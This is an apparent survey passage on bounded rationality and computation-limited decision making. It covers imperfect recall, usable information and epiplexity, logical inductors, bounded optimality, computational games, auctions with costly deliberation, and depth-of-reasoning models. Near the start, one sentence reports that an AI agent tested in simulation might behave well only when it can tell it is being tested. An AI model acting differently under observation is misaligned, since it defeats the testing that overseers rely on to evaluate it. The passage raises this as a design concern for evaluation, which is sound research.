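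Later work treats Aumann and colleagues' test as a form of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it causes. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a plan that passes the test a "CDT equilibrium". They look for such plans because finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. On their 61 test problems, a commercial program designed to guarantee the best plan failed on all but tiny cases. Forgetting can therefore make planning harder, and an agent with limited memory may need a more capable planner to write its rule.

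Tewolde and colleagues also describe AI systems that forget by design. A medical system that looks for blood donors might have to delete what it learns about people it rejects. Developers who test an AI agent in simulation may need it to be unable to tell whether it is being tested or has been tested before, since otherwise it might behave well only during testing.

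## Where computing differs from observing

The models so far represent a computation as a kind of observation. But a computation only works on data the agent already has, while looking inside the box gives the agent information from outside. This difference causes several problems for hidden-state models.

### Information that an agent can use

Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much data X reveal about a fact Y by how far knowing X would reduce uncertainty about Y. According to the data processing inequality, processing the data cannot increase this amount. For any function t,

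I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Suppose an agent faces many boxes, 40% of which are full, and each box has its own mathematical statement that determines what is in it. Before the agent reads a box's statement, its uncertainty about that box is 0.97 bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. Reading the statement removes all of this uncertainty in Shannon's sense, because the statement determines the contents. The computation then adds no information, although it raises the agent's expected winnings.

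Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on what the observer can do with the data. They start from a predictive family V, the set of prediction methods available to the observer. Each method f takes the data x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any of these methods can achieve:

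H_V(Y | X) = min_{f∈V} E[−log f[x](y)]

Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with having no data:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no data) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this is the same as Shannon's measure. Suppose instead that V contains only methods that take less than a second, and that none of them can tell true statements from false ones. The best method then gives every box a 0.4 chance of being full, so the statement contains no usable information, while the computation's output, "yes" or "no", contains 0.97 bits.

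Xu and colleagues say that usable information violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, argues that it does not, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The second description is more accurate because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon's measure, and usable information is a different quantity.

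Blackwell's ranking of signals has the same difficulty. Anyone with enough computing power could work out the answer from the statement, so the statement ranks at least as high as the answer. But to an agent that can't do the computation, the answer is worth $40 and the statement is worth nothing. Hidden-state modellers avoid this difficulty by adding an impossible world, in which the agent reads the same statement but the box is empty. Within the model, the statement then no longer determines the answer, and Blackwell's theorem applies again.

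The cost of thinking is harder to model correctly. In models like Ilut and Valchev's, that cost is proportional to the information the agent gains. An exact answer about the box gives 0.97 bits whether the check takes a second or a century, so the modeller has to account for the whole difference by changing κ, the cost per unit of information. This is a practical problem for anyone modelling people, because how much a person learns from thinking is a poor guide to how hard the thinking was.

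### Random to one observer, structured to another

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Pseudorandom generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on the conjecture that one-way functions exist.

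*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) describes how JAX, a machine learning library, generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. The output looks like noise to an ordinary observer, but someone with the seed can decrypt it and recover the ordered list. An observer with unlimited computing power wouldn't need the seed, because they could try every possible seed until one produced the output. Here a missing observation has the same effect as a missing computation. The same was true of Halpern and Pass's safe, where knowing half of the combination saved the agent from an impossible search. Examples like these are the best support for the hidden-state view.

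Finzi and colleagues separate what an observer can learn from data from what still looks random. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data, given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, or learnable structure, and the second is their time-bounded entropy, or apparent randomness. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy. But if the generator is good, its output would have nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy for a polynomial-time observer, and almost no epiplexity.

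Some datasets contain more to learn than others. Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells, each either on or off, and applied a fixed rule 48 times. The rule, which takes only eight bits to write down, sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models soon learned all there was to learn with rule 15, but made no progress with rule 30. With rule 54, they kept improving as they used more computing power, and the data had high epiplexity.

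A limited observer may even need to know more than an unlimited one. In another experiment with rule 54, a model with enough computing power to work through the steps one at a time apparently learned the short rule, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly. Models with less computing power had to find shortcuts, such as recognising patterns that travel along the row and predicting what happens when they collide.

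Hidden-state models represent this kind of learning poorly. A belief state can show an agent ruling out possibilities from a fixed list, but the travelling patterns are not on any list until someone notices them. Simon observed that the rules of chess fix the value of every position. AlphaZero, a program that started with only those rules, still had to learn about openings, tactics and the relative value of the pieces by playing against itself. If a model of a person who is still learning a subject contains only unknown answers, it therefore leaves out much of what they learn.

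*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to investors. An investor can learn a great deal from a simulation of a market crisis even if it contains no randomness, because the investor must discover the pattern from the price movements alone. If the investor also gets the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the price movements can collapse. The experiment with rule 54 suggests that this happens only if the investor has enough compute to run the code.

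### Probabilities for unproved statements

A proof cannot change the beliefs of a logically omniscient agent, which is already certain of every theorem. But if an agent's probabilities don't obey the laws of probability, ordinary conditioning may produce nonsense. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) imagine a reasoner who has not yet worked out how "and" applies to two statements, A and B. The reasoner might give a probability of 0.12 to "A and B" but only 0.01 to B. The usual formula for the probability of A given B then yields 0.12/0.01, or 1,200%.

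More time would correct this mistake, but the difficulty is general. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that making probabilities obey the laws of probability takes computation, so we cannot expect estimates made with limited computing power to obey them. The paper criticises Halpern and Pass, among others, for still having agents assign probabilities to the results of unfinished computations.

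A modeller can add impossible worlds so that the probabilities obey the laws again over the larger set. This works in the box problem, which has only two worlds. For all of arithmetic, the modeller might treat sentences as meaningless labels, start with a prior that favours simple patterns, and condition on the axioms one at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues show why this fails with the best-known prior of this kind, the universal semimeasure. Arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and the prior probability that the first n all hold shrinks to zero as n grows, so the conditional probabilities may not be well behaved.

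Garrabrant and colleagues instead drop the requirement that beliefs be consistent at every moment. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. A slow process proves theorems and publishes them. Traders buy and sell at the day's prices, using strategies that are computable in polynomial time and respond continuously to prices.

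Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader by the value of its holdings in every world that is consistent, by simple Boolean logic, with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no such trader exploits the market.

The criterion is a weaker version of the betting argument that Hacking questioned. A logical inductor can sell a share in a true sentence for 40 cents, but it cannot keep doing so forever after someone has proved it. A trader can also profit without knowing what a sentence means, for example by noticing that a sentence and its double negation have different prices.

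Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. They prove that every logical inductor's probabilities converge and, in the limit, obey all the laws of probability. They also prove that if a fast program generates a list of theorems, the inductor's probability for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if the proof won't appear until much later. If no fast method can predict the digits of π, the inductor's probability that a remote digit is 7 approaches 0.1.

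None of these results determines what probabilities the inductor assigns on a given day. It could set every probability to zero on day 23 and still meet the criterion. No computable formula gives the time the inductor will take to become nearly certain of a given theorem, because such a formula could be used to decide whether any sentence is provable, which no algorithm can do.

One long-run result does help the hidden-state view. Logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones, which resembles the condition in Skyrms's proof that thinking never lowers expected winnings when it is free. An agent may therefore have good reason to value thinking even if its beliefs are not yet consistent.

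### Learning from promises

A logical inductor has beliefs but does not make decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, study an agent that faces a series of decision problems. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates its reward, which is between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

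- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a sure payment x or the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises x. Because this promise is always correct, the agent cannot keep rejecting it, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis yield more than it promises on average, so the agent's estimate must also reach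 about 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn at least the larger of x and 1/2 on average, which requires learning to take the digit when x is below 1/2 and the sure payment when x is above 1/2.

If the agent faced a long series of boxes, with 40% of them full in no pattern it could detect, it would learn in the same way to take the $100. It would not need a probability for any particular statement.

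Oesterheld and colleagues' second reason to avoid logical omniscience is that a computation may concern the agent's own choice. Suppose one option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that follows a fixed program would know which option it was going to take, and would prefer the other one. This is a contradiction, so no such agent can exist. The agent that learns from promises takes the first option almost every time in the long run, because the second pays nothing whenever the agent tries it.

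Oesterheld and colleagues report that maximising expected reward using a logical inductor's probabilities fails because the agent would have to judge what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Their own agent learns only from rewards it has received. But its estimates need not obey the laws of probability, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could ensure that they do.

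Both theories are mainly useful for showing that a standard of rationality without logical omniscience is possible. They don't help much in predicting a person's behaviour, since they allow any mistake that eventually stops. Neither can determine what odds someone should accept today on an open conjecture, and Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory could. A psychologist who models one person and a few unproved facts can usually keep ordinary conditioning and use a short list of impossible worlds. The result will depend on how the modeller distributes probability, as it did in Cozic's weather forecast.

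### A policy could contain the answer

The Bellman equation, a standard tool for solving Markov decision processes, implies that the best policy takes the best action in every situation. An online essay, *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, argues that this is not true when computing power is limited.

The essay's example uses SHA-3, a hash function, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. The agent sees a scrambled string and has to guess how often the digit "e" appears in the original. The original is 512 random bits written as 128 hexadecimal digits. Each digit is equally likely to be any of 16 values (0 to 9 and a to f), so an agent that can't reverse the function should guess 8. The essay's figure is 32, which comes from dividing 512 by 16, but the argument does not depend on the number. In the essay's original string, "e" appears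 ten times.

A commenter objected that SHA-3 can turn different strings into the same output, so an output may not have a single original string. A random function that gives every string a different output would avoid this problem.

For this one input, a program could contain the instruction to answer "10", and it would give the right answer in almost no time. The same is true of every other input, so a limit on running time never rules out the right answer to a single question. But there are 2^512 possible inputs, and no program of a realistic size could contain the answers to more than a tiny fraction of them. The program that implements the best policy will almost certainly answer "8" here too, even though that is wrong for this input.

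Halpern and Pass's example of testing whether a number is prime also depends on this point. The situation is different when the agent has not observed something, such as the result of a coin toss. What the agent sees is compatible with both heads and tails, so there is a best choice given what it sees. In the hash example, the input allows only one answer, and the best choice given the input is to give that answer. Computing limits matter only when one program must handle many inputs.

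Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* therefore applies the standard of optimality to programs. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine in the same environment. The paper contrasts this with a chess program that would always find the right move but might take 10^50 times too long, and with metalevel rationality, which requires the best sequence of computations for each decision and so raises the problem of deciding how to decide. A designer can control only the program, which produces both the computations and the actions.

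A hidden-state modeller can still describe single choices as optimal by grouping all the inputs that look alike to the agent. If all scrambled strings look alike, the agent's belief state covers all possible originals, which contain eight "e"s on average, so 8 is the best guess. But which inputs look alike depends on the agent's program. If the agent had scrambled this string before and remembered it, it would answer 10. The modeller therefore has to know something about the program before writing down the belief state.

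If a person guesses eight and the observer modelling them knows the answer is ten, the observer cannot conclude from that guess that the person reasoned badly. To judge the person's method, the observer needs to see their answers to many such questions, including ones where eight is right.

### The cost of updating

Most hidden-state models penalize the agent for acquiring a signal but not for updating its beliefs afterwards. This matters little in small problems. The agent in the box problem has only two states to consider, and Ilut and Valchev's household only has to take a weighted average. But the number of states doubles with each added true-or-false fact. Forty such facts have about a trillion combinations, and Bayes's rule may require the agent to reconsider all of them after a single observation. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Bayesian updating is feasible only in environments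 that are small or highly structured.

In some cases, no fast method can satisfy Bayes's theorem. Finzi and colleagues prove this for one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Suppose x is a random string of n bits, and such a function pairs each possible x with a different output y, also of n bits. Both x and y have a probability of 2^−n, and the probability of y given x is 1. Bayes's theorem then requires the probability of x given y to be 1 as well. A fast model can learn the first three probabilities, but it would have to reverse the function to give the fourth.

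For the same reason, the order of the data can affect what a limited observer learns from it, whereas a perfect Bayesian would end up with the same beliefs in any order. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games. Some models were given the moves first and then the final position, which follows from the moves by simple bookkeeping. Others were given the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. With enough computing power, models trained on the second order predicted their data less accurately but learned more structure from it, and they were later better at judging which side was ahead.

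A few of the models in earlier sections limit or penalize updating. Wilson's agent can only move between a few memory states, and Halpern and Pass count the time a program takes to process evidence, though not the time the agent takes to choose the program. Bounded optimality accounts for updating automatically, because updating is part of running the program. But someone has to find the best program, which Oesterheld and colleagues describe as hard in general.

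A modeller can defend the assumption that updating takes no effort by saying that a formula only summarises behaviour, but not if the model is meant to describe how people think. A doctor might have to weigh 40 symptoms and conditions that all affect one another. A model with effortless updating predicts that the doctor will correctly revise the probability of every one of them as soon as a test result arrives. Even if the doctor in the model has to pay for the test, he or she is logically omniscient about what the result implies.

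## Games in which players must compute

Suppose the owner of the box offers to sell it for $75. The buyer hasn't done the computation and thinks the box has a 0.4 probability of containing $200, so it seems to be worth $80. But the owner can read the mathematical statement too. An owner who has done the computation will sell only an empty box, while an owner who hasn't, and who needs cash, will sell either way. If the buyer thinks the two kinds of owner are equally likely, the offer lowers the probability of a full box to 0.25 and the value of the box to $50. The buyer should refuse to pay $75 if the probability that the owner has done the computation is more than 0.1.

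The owner and the buyer have the same data, but the owner's conclusions from it are private information. The buyer has to guess at them, as firms in Harsanyi's games guess at each other's costs.

### Choosing a program to play

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, extended Harsanyi's games to players who must compute. In Harsanyi's games, known as Bayesian games, working out which action to pick takes no effort. In a Bayesian machine game, each player picks a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. The machine reads the player's type, along with some random bits if it needs them, and outputs the action. The game consists of:

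- a set of players and a set of machines they may use;
- a set of possible types for each player and for nature, with a probability distribution that everyone knows;
- a complexity function for each player, which assigns a number to each machine and input;
- a utility function for each player, u_i(t, a, c), where t lists the types, a the actions and c the complexities of all the players' machines.

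Complexity can mean running time, memory, program length, or the difficulty of switching from a familiar program to a new one. A set of machines is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to another machine while the others keep theirs.

An ordinary Bayesian game doesn't need a type for nature, because a modeller can include whatever nature decides in the players' types. When players must compute, a type for nature is useful because it can determine things a player hasn't worked out, such as how long a program will run. For a player who doesn't know whether a number is prime, Halpern and Pass give nature two types, "prime" and "composite", one of which is an impossible world. The probabilities of these types match the player's beliefs, and the payoff depends on nature's type instead of on the number.

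The players also choose which histories they can tell apart, whereas in standard game theory the rules of the game determine this. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2018) treat the machine's internal state as everything the player knows, so two histories look alike to a player if they leave the machine in the same state. If using more memory lowers utility, a player may rationally choose a machine that forgets. Because utility can depend on the complexity of everyone's computation, the model also covers races such as the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where a contestant who thinks for longer before pressing the buzzer is more likely to be right but may be too late.

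### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. In Halpern and Pass's version, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. They then subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a machine that always makes the same move, or 2 for using one that randomises.

If a player randomises, their average payoff before any charge is a weighted average of the payoffs from the three fixed moves, so at least one fixed move does as well and avoids the extra charge of 1. This means neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both players make fixed moves, at least one of them isn't winning, and that player would switch to the move that beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium, and the same argument works for any extra charge above zero.

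Halpern and Pass also consider a version in which the first 10,000 steps of computation don't reduce a player's payoff. A program that must stop after T coin tosses can produce only probabilities of the form m/2^T, so it cannot choose a move with probability exactly one third. Each player can only approximate that probability, and the other can gain very slightly by playing a fixed move, so this version has no exact equilibrium either.

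These results are less drastic than they sound. If randomising costs an extra cent and both players randomise evenly, neither can gain more than a cent by changing strategy, so players who wouldn't switch for a cent would keep randomising.

An exact equilibrium does exist if players can choose a machine at random without lowering their payoff, however much running the chosen machine lowers it. Halpern and Pass prove this for games with finitely many types and finitely many deterministic machines, provided that a program can compute the payoffs and the probabilities of the types. The proof treats each machine as a move in an ordinary game, which by Nash's theorem has an equilibrium in which players choose machines at random. Halpern and Pass also show that a program can make such a random choice.

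The assumption of free randomisation is easier to accept under Robert Aumann's interpretation, in which each player uses one definite machine and the probabilities are the other players' beliefs about which machine it is. The apparent randomness is then hidden information, as in Harsanyi's purification argument, which replaces random choice with small private differences in payoffs.

Walker and Wooders found that professional tennis players do not randomise their serves well, because they switch direction too often. Halpern and Pass suggest that randomising better would use up some of the server's concentration, and that predicting the serves would use up some of the receiver's. In their model, the server uses a pseudorandom generator with a short random seed. A receiver who knew the seed could predict every serve, but a receiver without it would gain too little from trying to justify the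 effort. This account is plausible, but Halpern and Pass did not measure how much concentration either task uses.

They admit that they could make almost any behaviour an equilibrium by assigning a high enough cost to every other program. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be imperfect because changing takes effort. That is true, but it doesn't help a modeller who infers the cost from the same behaviour the cost is meant to explain.

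### Automata in repeated games

Game theorists had studied computational limits in repeated games since the 1980s, mostly using finite automata. Abraham Neyman limited the number of memory states in 1985, and Ariel Rubinstein let players choose the number in 1986 but assumed they preferred fewer.

Both worked on the prisoner's dilemma. In Halpern and Pass's version, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get −3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. If they play a known number of rounds, they will never cooperate, according to the standard argument. They will defect in the last round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. In experiments, people often cooperate anyway.

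Neyman showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium when automata have a limited number of states. But the equilibrium strategies are complicated and need large automata, so Halpern and Pass doubt that these strategies explain why people cooperate. In their model, using memory lowers a player's payoff. A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. If the machine receives that move as an input, tit for tat needs no memory. The only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, which gains 2 but requires memory to count the rounds. A player who defects without counting will probably do so too early, and will lose at least 6 in the next round.

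Tit for tat is an equilibrium whenever the charge for memory is at least 2δ^N, where N > 2 is the number of rounds and players value each round at δ times the one before, with δ above one half. With 20 rounds and δ = 0.9, a charge of 0.25 is enough, which is about 1% of what each player earns by cooperating throughout. The round number becomes a hidden state because the player chooses not to count the rounds, despite being able to.

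Halpern and Pass propose testing the effect of counting effort separately by showing players a counter of the rounds remaining. If players then defect more towards the end, this would suggest they had been avoiding the effort of counting.

### Computing on someone else's problem

In a machine game, each player chooses a program before play begins. Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm instead model players who decide what to compute one step at a time, and who may work on each other's problems. In their main example, two delivery companies each have to plan routes for their trucks but don't have time to find the best ones. They could also pool their trucks and deliveries, but then someone has to plan the joint routes.

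Larson and Sandholm (2000), in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, give each company an anytime algorithm, which it can stop at any moment and which returns a better plan the longer it runs. Each company also has a performance profile, a statistical record of how plans have improved with computing time in similar cases. The profile is a tree in which each branch represents a possible improvement and is labelled with its probability, so a company can revise its forecast as it watches the current run.

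At a deadline, one company makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to pool and share the gains. If the other refuses, each uses its own plan. A company that knows it will receive the offer should compute only on its own problem, because it can expect at least the value of its own plan.

The company making the offer has a harder decision. If both companies know exactly how much their algorithms will achieve, the proposer should spend all its time on either its own plan or a joint plan, never dividing its time between the two. Suppose that by the deadline it could have a plan of its own worth 40 or a joint plan worth 100, and the other company will have a plan worth 50. The proposer should work on the joint plan, offer 50 and keep 50. If the joint plan would be worth only 80, the proposer would keep just 30, so it should plan its own routes instead.

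If the results of computing are uncertain, the proposer may switch between problems several times. It may even work on the other company's problem, to estimate the lowest offer that company will accept. If neither company knows who will make the offer, in some cases the only equilibrium requires them to choose at random what to compute.

Larson and Sandholm use the term deliberation equilibrium for an outcome in which no player can gain by changing any part of their own strategy, which covers both what to compute and what to offer or bid. *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* reports that in every common type of auction it studied, bidders sometimes use their own computing resources to work out a rival's valuation, which it calls strategic deliberation.

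It occurs even in a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who know their own values should bid them whatever their rivals do, so they don't need information about a rival. That information can be useful when bidders must compute their values. Suppose companies A and B are bidding for a delivery contract, which is worth nothing to a company that hasn't planned a route for it. A can plan its route at almost no cost, and the contract will then be worth $200 or $60 to A, with equal probability. B must spend $8 to plan its route, and the contract will then be worth $100 or nothing to B, also with equal probability.

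If B plans its route straight away, it makes a profit only if its value is $100 and A's is $60. This happens a quarter of the time and earns $40, so B gains $10 on average, or $2 after paying $8 for the planning. If B instead spends $1 to work out A's value first, half the time it finds that A's value is $200 and gives up, which saves the $8. Otherwise it plans its route. Its average gain over both cases, after costs, is $5. B should therefore start with A's problem, unless this costs more than $4.

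### Can better rules prevent this?

Designers of auctions and other mechanisms usually rely on the revelation principle. According to this principle, any outcome that a mechanism achieves in equilibrium can also be achieved by a mechanism in which everyone reports their type and has an incentive to do so truthfully. Larson and Sandholm show that the principle still holds if a company's type includes its algorithms, performance profiles, costs and data. But each company would have to report all of this, and the mechanism would have to do everyone's computing.

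Even reporting a type may take too much effort. In an example from Halpern and Pass, two players each hold a long string of bits. The strings are either identical or agree in at most k places, and the players have to say which. If each sends a mediator the first k + 1 bits, the mediator can compare them and answer correctly. With k = 9, ten bits are enough, even if the strings are thousands of bits long. If the players are rewarded only when they send fewer than k + 2 bits, reporting the whole string cannot be an equilibrium.

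Larson and Sandholm therefore consider mechanisms that hear only about values, as ordinary auctions do. They would like such a mechanism to meet four conditions:

- It leaves the bidders to do their own computing.
- Bidders have no reason to compute each other's values.
- Bidders have no reason to send a message that would convince others that their true value is impossible.
- The outcome depends on what the bidders do.

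They prove that no mechanism of this kind meets all four in every case. The delivery contract shows why. B works on A's problem because it wants to know whether its own planning is worth $8. The auctioneer could save B this work by announcing early on whether A's value is high, but the auctioneer knows only what A reports. If A's value is $60 and A reports it truthfully, B will plan its route and outbid A half the time, so A can expect only $30. If A instead reports $200, B will give up and A will get the contract for nothing, gaining $60. So if the announcement is informative enough to stop B from investigating A, A has a reason to lie.

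A mechanism that ignores the bids, such as a lottery, avoids the problem but is of little use. Larson and Sandholm suggest relaxing one of the conditions, for example by paying whoever can compute with the fewest resources to compute for everyone.

The theorem shows only that every such mechanism fails in some cases. The cases in the proof require a bidder that can solve a rival's problem with less computation than its own, and that bidder needs the rival's data. Where companies can keep their delivery lists secret, an ordinary auction may work well enough.

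### Depth of reasoning as a type

People who think about what others will do usually stop after a few steps of reasoning. In the beauty contest game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically and might pick any number, for an average of 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33. A level-2 player expects others to pick 33 and picks 22. Higher levels pick lower numbers, approaching the equilibrium of 0.

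According to *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024), Rosemarie Nagel found that guesses cluster around one or two steps of reasoning. In an experiment by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, 84% of subjects chose strategies matching levels 0 to 3. Quantal response equilibrium, the usual noise model for games, treats such choices as random errors around a best response.

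Tomasz Strzalecki made depth of reasoning part of a player's type in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014). A type consists of a depth k and a belief about the other players' types, which all have depths below k. He applied this to Rubinstein's email game, in which two players want to act together, but only when conditions are right. One player sees the conditions, and their computers then exchange confirmations automatically until one gets lost. By the standard argument, a player who has received no message won't act, so a player who fears that the other received none won't act either. Repeating this step for each further message implies that the players never act, however many messages get through. Players who can follow only a limited number of these steps can coordinate once they have exchanged enough messages.

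Unlike Harsanyi's players, players with these types cannot agree on the lottery that assigned their types. If two players both have depth 2, each is certain that the other is shallower, and both are wrong. No single lottery can produce these beliefs, since it would have to make each player deeper than the other. So a type represents a mistaken belief about the other player as well as a limit on reasoning.

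In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016), Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta let a player's depth of reasoning depend on its costs and benefits. The player takes another step of reasoning as long as it seems worth the effort. Suppose the first four steps cost $1, $2, $4 and $8, and each is worth $3 to the player. The player then takes two steps. If higher stakes raise the value of each step to $9, the same player takes all four.

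Alaoui and Penta also distinguish how deeply players can reason from the level at which they choose to act. A player who has thought four steps ahead may still make a level-2 choice if they expect a level-1 opponent. A player who suspects that the opponent has thought further can respond only to the steps they have understood themselves. An observer therefore can't tell from a guess of 22 in the beauty contest whether the player was unable to go further or expected others to stop early. Alaoui and Penta ran an experiment that varied the payoffs and subjects' beliefs about their opponents, and the results supported their model over theories with a fixed depth of reasoning.

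Another way to separate the two is to ask people what they expect. Gill and Rosokha (2026) did this for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*. They asked subjects for their strategies and their beliefs about other people's, and classified a substantial fraction as level 1 or 2. Subjects with greater cognitive ability and more experience tended to reason at higher levels. The effect of experience suggests that depth of reasoning isn't a fixed trait, and a model that treats it as fixed may predict badly once people have practised.

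### When others expect you to think

The value of thinking depends on what an agent doesn't yet know and, in a game, also on whether others expect the agent to think. *Expectation Conformity in Strategic Cognition* (Pavan and Tirole, 2026) studies games in which each player first decides, unseen by the others, how much to think or investigate, and then chooses an action. In the paper's central example, the first decision sets the precision of a private signal about an unknown fact ω.

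In a simple version from Pavan and Tirole, each of two players learns the fact ω, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, either exactly or not at all. Each player loses the square of the distance between their action and 1 + ω + β × (the other's action). When one player does more, the other wants to do more if β is positive, as two firms adopting the same technology might, and less if β is negative, as competing suppliers might. The table gives the value of learning ω to one player.

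| What the players expect | β = 1/2 | β = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both will learn ω | 4 | 0.44 |
| Only the other player will learn ω | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| The other player will not learn ω | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the other player knows ω, and the rows differ only in whether that player expects this one to know it too. With β = 1/2, the other player responds more strongly to ω when they expect this player to know it, so this player loses more by not knowing it.

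Suppose β = 1/2 and learning costs 3. If each player expects the other to learn, learning is worth 4, so both learn. If each expects the other not to learn, learning is worth 1, so neither does. Both outcomes are equilibria, so two equally able pairs could face the same problem and only one pair understand it. If instead β = −1/2 and learning costs 0.6, exactly one player learns.

Pavan and Tirole call the general condition expectation conformity. It holds between two patterns of thinking if each player gains at least as much by switching from the first to the second when everyone expects and follows the second as when everyone expects and follows the first. They prove that two patterns can both be equilibria, for some costs of thinking, if and only if this condition holds. Their central example can have several symmetric equilibria if β is positive but only one if it is negative, as long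 as the signals are normally distributed.

The result doesn't depend on any particular theory of the costs of thinking, but it shows only that several equilibria are possible. Pavan and Tirole prove it by constructing cost functions to fit the two patterns, and real costs may be quite different.

In a two-player zero-sum game, thinking can be wasted. In another example, each player chooses 1 or −1, and player i receives (a_i − a_j)ω, where ω is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Learning ω costs 1 and, before that cost, raises a player's expected payoff by exactly 1 whatever the other player does. In one equilibrium, neither player learns ω and both get 0. In another, both learn it, their advantages cancel out, and both get −1. Pavan and Tirole describe the second outcome as a cognitive trap.

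Such games can also model limited depth of reasoning without giving players mistaken beliefs about each other. The unknown is now a series of independent random variables, each with mean zero, and a player who thinks more deeply learns more of them in order. Suppose β = 1/2, the shallower player has learned only ω₁, and the deeper player has learned ω₁ and ω₂. The shallower player plays 2 + 2ω₁, and the deeper player plays 2 + 2ω₁ + ω₂. The deeper player predicts the shallower one perfectly. The shallower player acts as if ω₂ did not exist, despite knowing that the other has learned it.

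This is rational only because the payoffs are quadratic and the unexplored facts average zero, so that a player's best action depends only on averages. By contrast, a buyer who knows that the owner of the box has done the computation would be foolish to ignore the offer to sell, because it is evidence that the box is worth less.

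## When random choice is hidden information in another form

A Boltzmann chooser with β = 0.02 per dollar takes a full box 88% of the time and an empty one 12% of the time, although it hasn't done the computation. The first section gave this as an objection to the noise model. But the Boltzmann formula has three well-known derivations. In one, the apparent noise is information the analyst lacks, and in another it is information the agent lacks.

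### Luce's axiom

In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce started from choice probabilities alone. He assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available, an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose someone chooses tea over water with odds of 2 to 1, and coffee over water with odds of 3 to 1. By the axiom, the same odds hold when all three drinks are on offer, so the person chooses tea a third of the time, coffee half the time and water a sixth of the time.

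The general proof in *Conditional Logit Models* (Heckman, 2023) also assumes that every option has some chance of being picked. If w_i is the odds of choosing option i over a fixed benchmark, which can be any option, the axiom implies that P(i) = w_i / Σ_j w_j. Defining the value of option i as v_i = ln(w_i)/β turns this into the Boltzmann formula.

The axiom involves no hidden information. It restricts the probabilities without giving a cause for them, and v is just another way of writing the odds. A modeller who puts dollars into the formula, as in the box problem, must also assume that the log odds rise in proportion to the dollars.

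### Tastes that the analyst cannot see

In 1927, Louis Thurstone proposed that people draw a value at random for each option and then choose the option with the highest value. Economists call this a random utility model. The textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) writes the utility of each option as v_i + ε_i, where the researcher knows v_i (up to some parameters) and treats the taste shock ε_i as random. The agent knows both parts and always chooses the option with the highest utility.

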